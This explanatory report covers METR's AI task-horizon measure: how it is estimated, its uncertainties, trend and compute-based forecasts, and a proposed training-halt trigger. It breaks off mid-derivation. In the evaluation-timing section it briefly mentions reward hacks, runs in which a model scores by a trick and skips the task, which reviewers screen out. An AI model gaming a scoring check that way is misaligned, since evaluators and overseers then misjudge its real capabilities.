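# Predicting AI task horizons before training and measuring them after it

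## Task horizons, training runs and the timing problem for a halt

An AI model's task horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the working time a skilled person needs for them. Since no model succeeds every time, a horizon comes with a success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 as the "time horizon", and its chart of horizons against release dates has become a standard picture of AI progress.

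Some people who want to limit AI development would adopt a horizon trigger, a rule requiring developers to stop training stronger models once models reach a set task horizon, such as a working month. The danger level is the horizon that the parties to the rule do not want any model to reach.

Using a task horizon to trigger a halt creates a timing problem. A halt on training works only if it takes effect before a model at the danger level exists, but a horizon can be measured only by testing a model that is already at least partly trained. Whoever runs the trigger must either wait for a measurement that may come too late or act on a forecast that may be wrong.

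### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the original method for measuring task horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and found the task length at which each model's success rate crossed 50%. The tasks came from two existing test sets, RE-Bench (machine-learning research) and HCAST (mostly software work), plus 66 new, shorter tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a task horizon of around 110 minutes.

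METR has since enlarged the collection to 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-examination of METR's data, describes how each task gets its length. Typically, about four people attempt the task while being timed. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, there were too few usable times, so METR uses an expert's value instead.

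According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people METR times are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the model, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. But they start without background, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code base would often need less time, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overestimate the time an expert needs on the job.

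The model then works on the tasks inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. METR adjusts the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then does six independent runs on each task in the main set. A scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure.

What remains is to fit a curve. If *p*(*t*) is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes, METR assumes that

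$$\log\left(\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α is larger for abler models, and β gives the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. METR estimates both from the model's successes and failures, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. At a success rate of 50% the odds are one to one and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon *h* is the value of *t* that makes the right side vanish:

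$$h = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fit gives α = 3.6 and β = 0.6. The 50% horizon is then 2⁶, or 64 minutes. For a 32-minute task the log-odds are 3.6 − 0.6 × 5 = 0.6, a 65% chance of success, and for a 128-minute task the chance is 35%. The 80% horizon is only about 13 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon, and METR found roughly the same gap for real models in its first study. The model still has a 23% chance of completing a 256-minute task, which is four times its 50% horizon. So a trigger set at a 50% horizon of one month would permit models that already complete a fair number of tasks longer than a month.

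The 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long a model can run on its own, and models usually finish a task several times faster than a person. A long task must also be a connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

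Nguyen and Fithian tested the formula's assumption of a straight line by fitting the shape of the relation between human time and difficulty for the models to the data. They found it nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a tenfold gain. Frontier models passed that flat stretch some time ago, but there could be another at longer horizons, where there is little data so far. This is a concern for anyone who wants to set a trigger at weeks or months. Nguyen and Fithian want anyone who extends the measure to longer tasks to publish the conversion curve alongside the horizons.

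A model's horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes. A rule based on a 40-hour horizon is therefore not definite unless it names a set of tasks.

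### The stages of a run, and when each reading becomes possible

A training run is the whole process that produces one model. At a frontier company, it starts with trial runs, in which engineers train small models to choose the settings for the large one and predict how it will turn out. Next, in pretraining, the large model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to carry out work, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. The company then tests the finished model, usually uses it internally, and may release it. Throughout training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that they can test while the run continues.

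Companies seldom publish how long their training runs take. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) reports outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. The writer is pseudonymous and is summarizing other people's guesses, and the figure may leave out much of post-training because the comment is about pretraining. gw also infers from public information that five to six months separated an OpenAI model code-named Spud (about March 2026) from GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining.

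How long a test takes is better documented. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. The thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day, but METR has to restart runs when the infrastructure breaks down or a task needs repair. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, runs in which the model got its score through a trick instead of doing the task, and check whether the model was allowed to use enough text. An unreleased model takes extra work at the start because METR has to set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface.

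| Stage | Best public figure for its length | Reading that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Small trial runs | No good figure | Forecasts from earlier models, from planned training compute and from the trial runs |
| Pretraining | Three to four months for the largest runs, perhaps with some post-training | Pretraining loss (how badly the model predicts text it has not seen); first tests of checkpoints |
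| Post-training | No good figure | Tests of checkpoints on the tasks themselves |
| Testing | At least one to two weeks for METR's tasks | First horizon of the finished model |
| Internal use | No good figure; the company decides | Repeated tests; records of how the model does at real work |
| Release | Open-ended | Measurement by outsiders |

The operator of a trigger can therefore take a reading at four moments: before the run, during it, at its end, and after release. Before the run there is no model to test, so the operator has to infer the task horizon from other models and from the planned training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the run will use. During the run, the operator can also base the inference on the pretraining loss and, later, on test results from checkpoints. At the end of the run, the operator can measure the finished model, but by then someone could copy,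 steal or use it. After release the measurement may be more thorough, but a halt can no longer prevent the release.

At the recent rate, the best measured task horizon doubles in about four months, about as long as a large training run takes. A forecast made when a run begins therefore has to cover roughly one doubling, and more if post-training and testing add months.

A plan to act when a point on METR's public chart crosses the line would rely on the last of the four moments. METR publishes a horizon once the model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in, and it warns that a long time can pass between the start of a measurement and its publication. It also does not measure every model. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon, and cautions against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable systems. A trigger would work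 only if developers had a duty to give evaluators access to models before release.

### Where the measurements stand in late 2026

Horizons have grown faster than the tasks used to measure them. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon on METR's chart, at about five hours. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the models had by then solved most of the tasks in the collection.

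A ceiling of this kind weakens the upper end of the interval more than the lower. To find the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, and it had few longer ones. In a progress report that February, METR (2026) noted that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The enlarged collection had none over 30 hours. With so few long tasks, a handful of successes or failures moves the estimate a lot.

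On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The notice is about how far to trust a single measurement. METR's page has no rule that drops models above 16 hours from its trend line, so using 16 hours as an official cut-off in a trigger would go beyond what METR has said.

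Even horizon estimates below 16 hours are uncertain. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) said that task selection often introduces uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction. Reasonable alternatives to the standard curve also lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. This is partly because failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which makes it cross the 50% line at a longer task length.

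The human times also contain error, which METR's standard analysis ignores by treating each task's length as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that random error in the times widens the confidence intervals by only 14%. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as such people differ among themselves, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. None of this changes the growth rate much, so the chart is more reliable for how fast horizons are growing than for how long they are, but a trigger for a halt depends on their length.

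METR responded to the ceiling on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update based on tests of public models. In the full title, they add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new collection includes tasks far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article relaying The Information's reporting, states that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

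Forty hours is two and a half times the level at which METR had called its measurements unreliable in May, so the new tasks extend the range it can measure. They also make the human times less certain. Faisal reports that these are mostly estimates in the new collection, whereas the older one had measured times for about 70% of its tasks. Long tasks are hard to time directly because they take so much labour. If four people attempt each task, a single task of one working month takes four months of skilled labour, and a hundred such tasks would take more than 30 years. A danger level of a month or more will therefore probably always depend on someone's estimate of how long the work would have taken.

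For the update, METR also tested models on tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's own use, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR still rated Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above the bar on test design, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But the judgment tasks are few, and they don't produce a time horizon that could be plotted on the same axis as the software results.

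How much this matters for a trigger depends on which danger the parties fear. METR's tasks are close to a direct test of whether a model can write and run software for weeks without help. But if the parties fear a model that can take over AI research, choosing what to work on may be the slowest part to automate, and a horizon measured on checkable tasks would then reach the trigger's threshold before a model could take over that research.

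In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that second point using figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart for comparable models are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. These ratios are less exact than they look, because the higher figures were converted from a general index of AI capability and METR did not measure them. Some of the tasks that staff give to a model may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Still, these corrections would not easily close so large a gap, and the gap fits METR's own finding that models do worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks the result.

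The gap complicates a horizon trigger but does not rule one out. A danger level is a number on a particular scale, and the parties could define it on METR's tasks while knowing that horizons on office work are far shorter. They could not agree on "one month" without specifying the scale, because a company under pressure to stop would have every reason to pick a scale on which its model's horizon is only minutes.

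### Halt proposals and the task horizon

Nguyen and Fithian credit the chart with helping to set off advocacy for a slowdown by people including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea reached American front pages in the summer of 2026. They also repeat a comparison between the chart and the Keeling Curve, the long record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide that gave climate policy a common reference.

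The best-known calls for a halt name capabilities only in general terms. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but gave no test for "more powerful". The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for an international halt, puts its numerical limits on training compute.

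No treaty, in force or in draft, appears to contain a trigger based on task horizons. The idea has only been suggested, and an enforceable version would still need to specify which tasks count, what success rate applies, who supplies the human completion times, and when during a training run the developer must hand over a model for testing.

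## Forecasting the next model's horizon from the trend of earlier models

The simplest forecast uses only the horizons of models already released and the date on which the planned run will end. The operator picks out the models that had a longer horizon than every earlier release, plots the logarithm of each horizon against the release date, and fits a straight line:

$$\log_2 h(t) = a + \frac{t}{D} + \varepsilon$$

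Here *h*(*t*) is the horizon of a record-setting model released at time *t*, *a* sets the height of the line, *D* is the doubling time, and ε is that model's distance from the line. To forecast *m* months ahead, the operator extends the line, which multiplies the horizon by 2 to the power *m*/*D*.

A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because the data contain no slowdown yet, and tiny differences between the points would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

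The forecast needs an interval, because the next model may lie off the line and because the line itself is uncertain. If *n* models have release dates *tᵢ* with mean *t̄*, and *s* is the typical scatter around the line in doublings, the standard error of a forecast for date *t*\* is

$$s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t^*-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

Under the root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter, 1/*n* for the uncertain height of the line, and the last term for the uncertain slope. The last term grows as the forecast moves away from the middle of the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 11 models came out three months apart and scatter around the line by half a doubling. For a model released ten months after the last of them, the standard error is 0.66 doublings, and a 95% interval runs from about a third of the central forecast to nearly three times it. This interval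 assumes that the slope will stay the same.

The dates also need adjusting. METR's chart uses release dates, but a model already has its abilities when training ends, which is when a halt has to take effect. If companies take two months to release a finished model and horizons double every four months, a model that finishes training today has a horizon about 40% longer than the trend line's value for today.

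### How the measured doubling time has changed

In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate they grow 3.3-fold a year.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its enlarged collection of tasks. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, though METR had to keep its old estimates for models released before 2023. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

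The old and new trends are based on mostly the same models, and METR attributes the change to its new estimates. Its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revised trend describes a slightly different quantity. The starting year matters even more than the tasks, since the revised estimates give a doubling time of 196, 131 or 89 days depending on how far back the trend goes. An agreement that relied on a trend forecast would have to specify both the tasks and the starting year.

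Errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation of ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, their speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and recent horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written soon after the January revision, gives a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year. According to Faisal, METR's November 2026 update gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

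### A worked example for 2026

In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A seven-month doubling time gives 10/7, or 1.43, doublings over the following ten months. That multiplies the horizon by 2.7, for a forecast of 32 hours in December. The same calculation with faster growth gives much longer horizons:

| Assumed growth | Doublings in ten months | Forecast for November 2026 | Forecast for December 2026 |
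|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 1.4 | 29 hours | 32 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 2.5 | 57 hours | 68 hours |
| Tenfold a year | 2.8 | 67 hours | 82 hours |

The horizon in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues is about a working week. If we take that as 40 hours, it lies between the top two rows of the table, and growth from 12 to 40 hours in nine months means a doubling time of just over five months.

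But that result depends heavily on where the calculation starts. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes. Growth from there to 40 hours a year later means a doubling every 4.1 months, much closer to METR's trend. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was probably too high. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein called it "extremely noisy" at the time. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* also noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, although its 50% horizon was well above the earlier trend.

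A forecast should therefore start from the height of the fitted line, which averages over many models, rather than from the newest point. In this example, the starting point adds more uncertainty than the slope. If the 12-hour estimate is exactly right, METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 gives a December forecast of between 44 and 86 hours, a factor of two. The interval for the 12-hour estimate itself spans a factor of 12.

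The choice of slope also matters less over shorter periods. During a four-month training run, horizons grow by a factor of 1.5 if they double every seven months and by 2.2 if they grow tenfold a year. Reasonable choices about how METR measures a horizon can shift it by about as much.

### Whether reinforcement learning gave a one-time push

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that METR's horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. On Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best result began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning.

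Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a more careful test of eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, used it to predict later models, then moved the date forward and did it again. They judged the curves mainly by their error over the next six months. On METR's horizons, Epoch AI's index and a set of mathematics benchmarks, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

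This is good evidence that progress sped up, but the rate remains uncertain. Several curves that bend upward fit the data nearly as well as the pair of lines. The measures that showed acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

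*METR Time Horizons* presents a budget-based argument for a one-time push. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of training compute, so companies could increase it much faster than their total spending. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. On this view, horizons would return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, but two years at the faster pace would leave them about ten times longer than the old trend would have.

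METR's results do not yet show the slowdown. The doubling time was 3.6 months in November 2026, about what the post found at the start of the year, though the post's forecast runs to the end of 2027. A forecast based on an earlier version of the argument was also inaccurate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly strong reasons to expect unusually fast progress in 2025 as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. The companies did scale it up, but there was no very large jump. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024.

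AI's contribution to research may be a new cause of the fast pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI now speeds up the company's research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence. More broadly, it estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

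If AI is speeding up its own development, the slope could steepen again just as the boost from reinforcement learning ends. The change would be hard to detect in the fitted trend until several new models had come out. An operator forecasting only the next model has good reason to use the recent slope, since the predicted slowdown has not appeared, but past data cannot show how long that slope will last.

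### How past forecasts turned out

Few people have published dated numerical forecasts of METR's horizons. Cotra did so on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent pace might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

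By early March she thought this much too low. She wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that METR's collection had 19 software tasks estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With ten months to go, she no longer found it very plausible that models would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, precisely specified projects that would have taken people weeks or months. She now guessed that, if anyone could still measure the horizon, it would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

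If the horizon of a working week reported in November is about right, the outcome is at the 80th percentile of her January forecast and well under half of her March figure, with a few weeks of the year left. The January forecast gave too much weight to the slow trend since 2019. The March figure relied on one very noisy new measurement and on successes in projects whose specifications were much more precise than those of METR's tasks.

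A mechanical forecast could have been more accurate, but only with the right slope. Extending METR's revised trends from Opus 4.5's horizon in January to 20 November would have given 19 hours with the trend since 2019, 36 with the trend since 2023 and 90 with the trend since 2024. The middle forecast is close to 40 hours, but the January data gave no clear reason to choose it over the others. The 40 hours is itself uncertain because the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

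According to Naam, the 80% horizon of OpenAI's models on its staff's real work tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If the parties to an agreement defined the danger level using tasks of that kind, they would need a separate trend line, and the few months of data available are not enough to fit one.

### One unusually large run

The trend line's only input is the release date, so it gives a model trained with ten times the usual compute the same predicted horizon as an ordinary model released on the same day. Its forecasts have worked as well as they have because training compute, algorithms and data tended to improve together, so the date could stand in for all three. The date stops being a good proxy if a developer suddenly spends far more than the usual growth would imply.

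The interval around the trend line is based on the scatter of past models, so it gives little protection against underestimating a model from an unusually large training run. METR's January revision contains only 11 models that set a record when they came out. If few of those came from unusually large runs, their scatter is almost no help in estimating how far above the line such a model could be.

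Evidence from past large training runs is mixed. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt counted several runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, none of which had produced a very large jump. Claude Mythos, a larger family of models than Anthropic's Opus, may have produced one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's index scores and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the points quite well. METR's assessment is evidence against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by a steeper slope. The refit is weak evidence because it depends on dprkay's guess that one of the chart's unnamed models belongs to the Mythos family, but it shows how easily a jump and a faster trend can look alike when there are only a few points.

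Unreleased models make the problem worse. METR's chart shows the public frontier, but a company may start its next large run from an internal model that is already better. An operator who knows only the public record would then start the forecast too low.

### When equal multiples are not equal steps

The straight-line forecast treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian examined this assumption with item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardized tests. Their method gives each task a difficulty, based on which models solve it, and each model an ability, based on which tasks it solves. They then use a flexible curve to convert human working time into difficulty. This curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a tenfold gain is easier there than elsewhere.

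On tasks left out of the fitting, the method predicted success better than the straight-line formula did. Most of the gain was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the two methods made nearly the same predictions. The researchers don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Their most useful result for forecasting is that the models' abilities, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart is in effect a plot of ability, so the acceleration in 2024 was probably not a side effect of models crossing the flat stretch. Forecasting a longer horizon therefore requires both a trend in ability and a conversion from ability into hours. The data for the conversion end at 30 hours, so a forecast of a horizon of weeks or months has to assume that the curve continues in a straight line.

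That assumption greatly affects when a model is forecast to reach a trigger set at a working month. Suppose the best horizon is 40 hours and has been doubling every four months. Reaching 170 hours, about a month of work, takes a little over eight months if each doubling of task length keeps adding as much difficulty as before. If each doubling adds twice as much difficulty, it takes nearly 17 months at the same rate of growth in ability. If each adds half as much, it takes about four months, which is hardly longer than one large training run.

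Cotra gives a reason to expect the faster case. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a month-long software project usually splits into smaller pieces that workers can do at the same time. If models that can do 80-hour tasks can also manage one another, they may be able to make progress on projects of any size, and the horizon measured by one person's working time would rise sharply. Her colleague Tom suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large human team would need, a measure that would rise more slowly. Cotra doubts that the division of labour will work completely, since splitting a six-month project into pieces that can be done without anyone understanding the whole might itself be a two-month task.

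## Forecasting a horizon from planned training compute

A forecast based on planned training compute can reflect the size of a run, unlike the trend line. A developer has to reserve chips before a large run starts, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use. An operator who had that estimate would still need a rule for converting compute into a task horizon.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build such a rule from one equation:

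$$Y = F(AC)$$

*Y* is the 50% horizon, *C* is the training compute, and *A* is a multiplier for better algorithms. If new methods let a developer reach the same result with a third of the compute, *A* has tripled. The product *AC* is the effective compute, and *F* is whatever smooth function turns effective compute into a horizon. If *F* is a power law, then

$$\log Y = \alpha + \gamma \log A + \gamma \log C$$

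Here α is a constant (unrelated to the α in METR's success curve) and γ is the compute exponent. With γ = 0.5, the horizon doubles if either compute or algorithmic efficiency quadruples.

### Why horizons would grow in proportion to compute

Let *g* stand for a yearly growth rate, meaning the yearly increase in a quantity's natural logarithm. The equation above then gives

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

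To get rid of *g_A*, Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard model from the economics of research. They assume that algorithms improve at a speed that depends on *E*, the compute a company spends on experiments:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\delta} E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is larger if experiments speed up progress more, and δ is larger if new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *A* to the power −δ times *E* to the power λ. That growth rate stays constant when the rise in *E* exactly offsets the rise in *A*, which happens when *g_A* = (λ/δ) *g_E*. Because compute is growing so fast, half of any gap between the actual growth rate and this one closes within months.

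If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research compute, both grow at the rate *g* of the total, and

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\delta}\right) g$$

The coefficient of *g* is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/δ at OpenAI. Together these give a coefficient of 0.89, so horizons should grow almost as fast as compute. This fits the data from 2018 to 2025, when OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

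The derivation assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, so that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labour could change the result much more. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without extra compute. That assumption looks less safe now than in November 2025, because METR has concluded that AI probably drove much of Anthropic's recent speed-up.

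The power law is partly an inference from past trends. If horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, γ must have been constant, and only a power law has a constant γ. But horizon growth has since sped up, with the doubling time falling from seven months to under four.

### The projection of a one-month horizon in 2033

Whitfill and colleagues used the proportional rule to estimate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect horizons. They divided OpenAI's past horizon growth by its past compute growth, then multiplied that ratio by the compute growth implied by the company's spending forecasts, which The Information had published. On those forecasts, compute grows at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Longer horizons and higher success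 rates are delayed more because more of the growth they need falls in the slow years. They also offer a web tool that forecasts horizons from any path of compute.

The dates already look too late. Even without a slowdown, at one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025 would have reached 40 hours in early 2028. METR's November 2026 update already puts the best models at about that level. Horizon growth may still be proportional to compute growth, since the slowdown hasn't started and OpenAI's compute may have grown faster than before, but the update makes the historical ratio between them an unreliable constant for forecasting.

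### Testing the power law on Llama and Qwen

A family of models that share a training method but differ in compute gives a more direct test. *A* is then constant, so a plot of log *Y* against log *C* should be a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues chose two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They imputed most of the horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. They also had results for Llama on METR's own tasks, but they give these less weight because the tests were run less carefully than METR's usual ones.

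The test has 30 data points but fewer than 30 models, because the same model appears once for each benchmark. Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to all the points and a separate intercept for each pairing of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the intercepts (the shared-slope R²).

The points level off at the top of the range. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), therefore had far less text per parameter than the smallest, with eight billion, and used its compute less efficiently. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues estimated each model's pretraining loss from a published formula, then replaced the model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same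 loss. This correction raised R² to 0.949.

A curve that bends downward fits even better, with an R² of 0.972. If that bend is real, each further tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon by a smaller factor than the one before, and a slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues regard their evidence as consistent with a power law but not decisive, because it comes from only two families.

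### The size of the compute exponent

The slope within the two families is about 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute.

A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, gives a higher figure. The writer matched METR's horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and fitted a line across all the models that had both. The exponent was 0.694, with an R² of 0.73. A fit to only four GPT models gave 0.509. The writer warns that the first exponent reflects better algorithms and data as well as more compute. For example, Qwen2 72B took about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon, so compute can't explain the difference.

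The size of this distortion can be estimated from the growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms improve threefold over the same year, log *A* rises by 0.68 for each unit of log *C*. A line through models of different years then has a slope of 1.68 times γ, and a true exponent of 0.45 appears as 0.76. The forum post's 0.694 is therefore roughly what we would expect if the exponent within families were right. METR adds to the problem by mostly testing models that were at the frontier when they came out, so compute and release date rise together. In the forum post's analysis, release date predicted horizons better than compute did.

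*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. It relates that scale to METR's horizons (R² = 0.85) and, separately, to training compute within three generations of Llama. Together, the two relations provide a cross-check by giving an exponent for horizon against compute in each generation: 0.66 for the first Llama, 0.74 for Llama 2 and 0.44 for Llama 3.1.

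| Models compared | Compute exponent γ | Horizon multiplied by, for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| All models with public data, of different ages (forum post) | 0.69 | 4.9 |
| Four GPT models of different ages (forum post) | 0.51 | 3.2 |
| Within Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 (Whitfill and colleagues) | 0.45 | 2.8 |
| Within Llama 3.1 (from Ho and colleagues) | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| Average within three Llama generations (from Ho and colleagues) | 0.62 | 4.2 |

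The two estimates for Llama 3.1 use some of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ho and colleagues are also more suspicious of their Llama 3.1 result than of the other two, because they can't explain why it is so low. A range of 0.44 to 0.74 fairly summarizes what is known from models that share a recipe.

### Why many small errors could produce a power law

There is also a theoretical reason to expect horizons to rise as a power of compute. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then *p* to the power *n*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the number of steps at which success falls to 50%:

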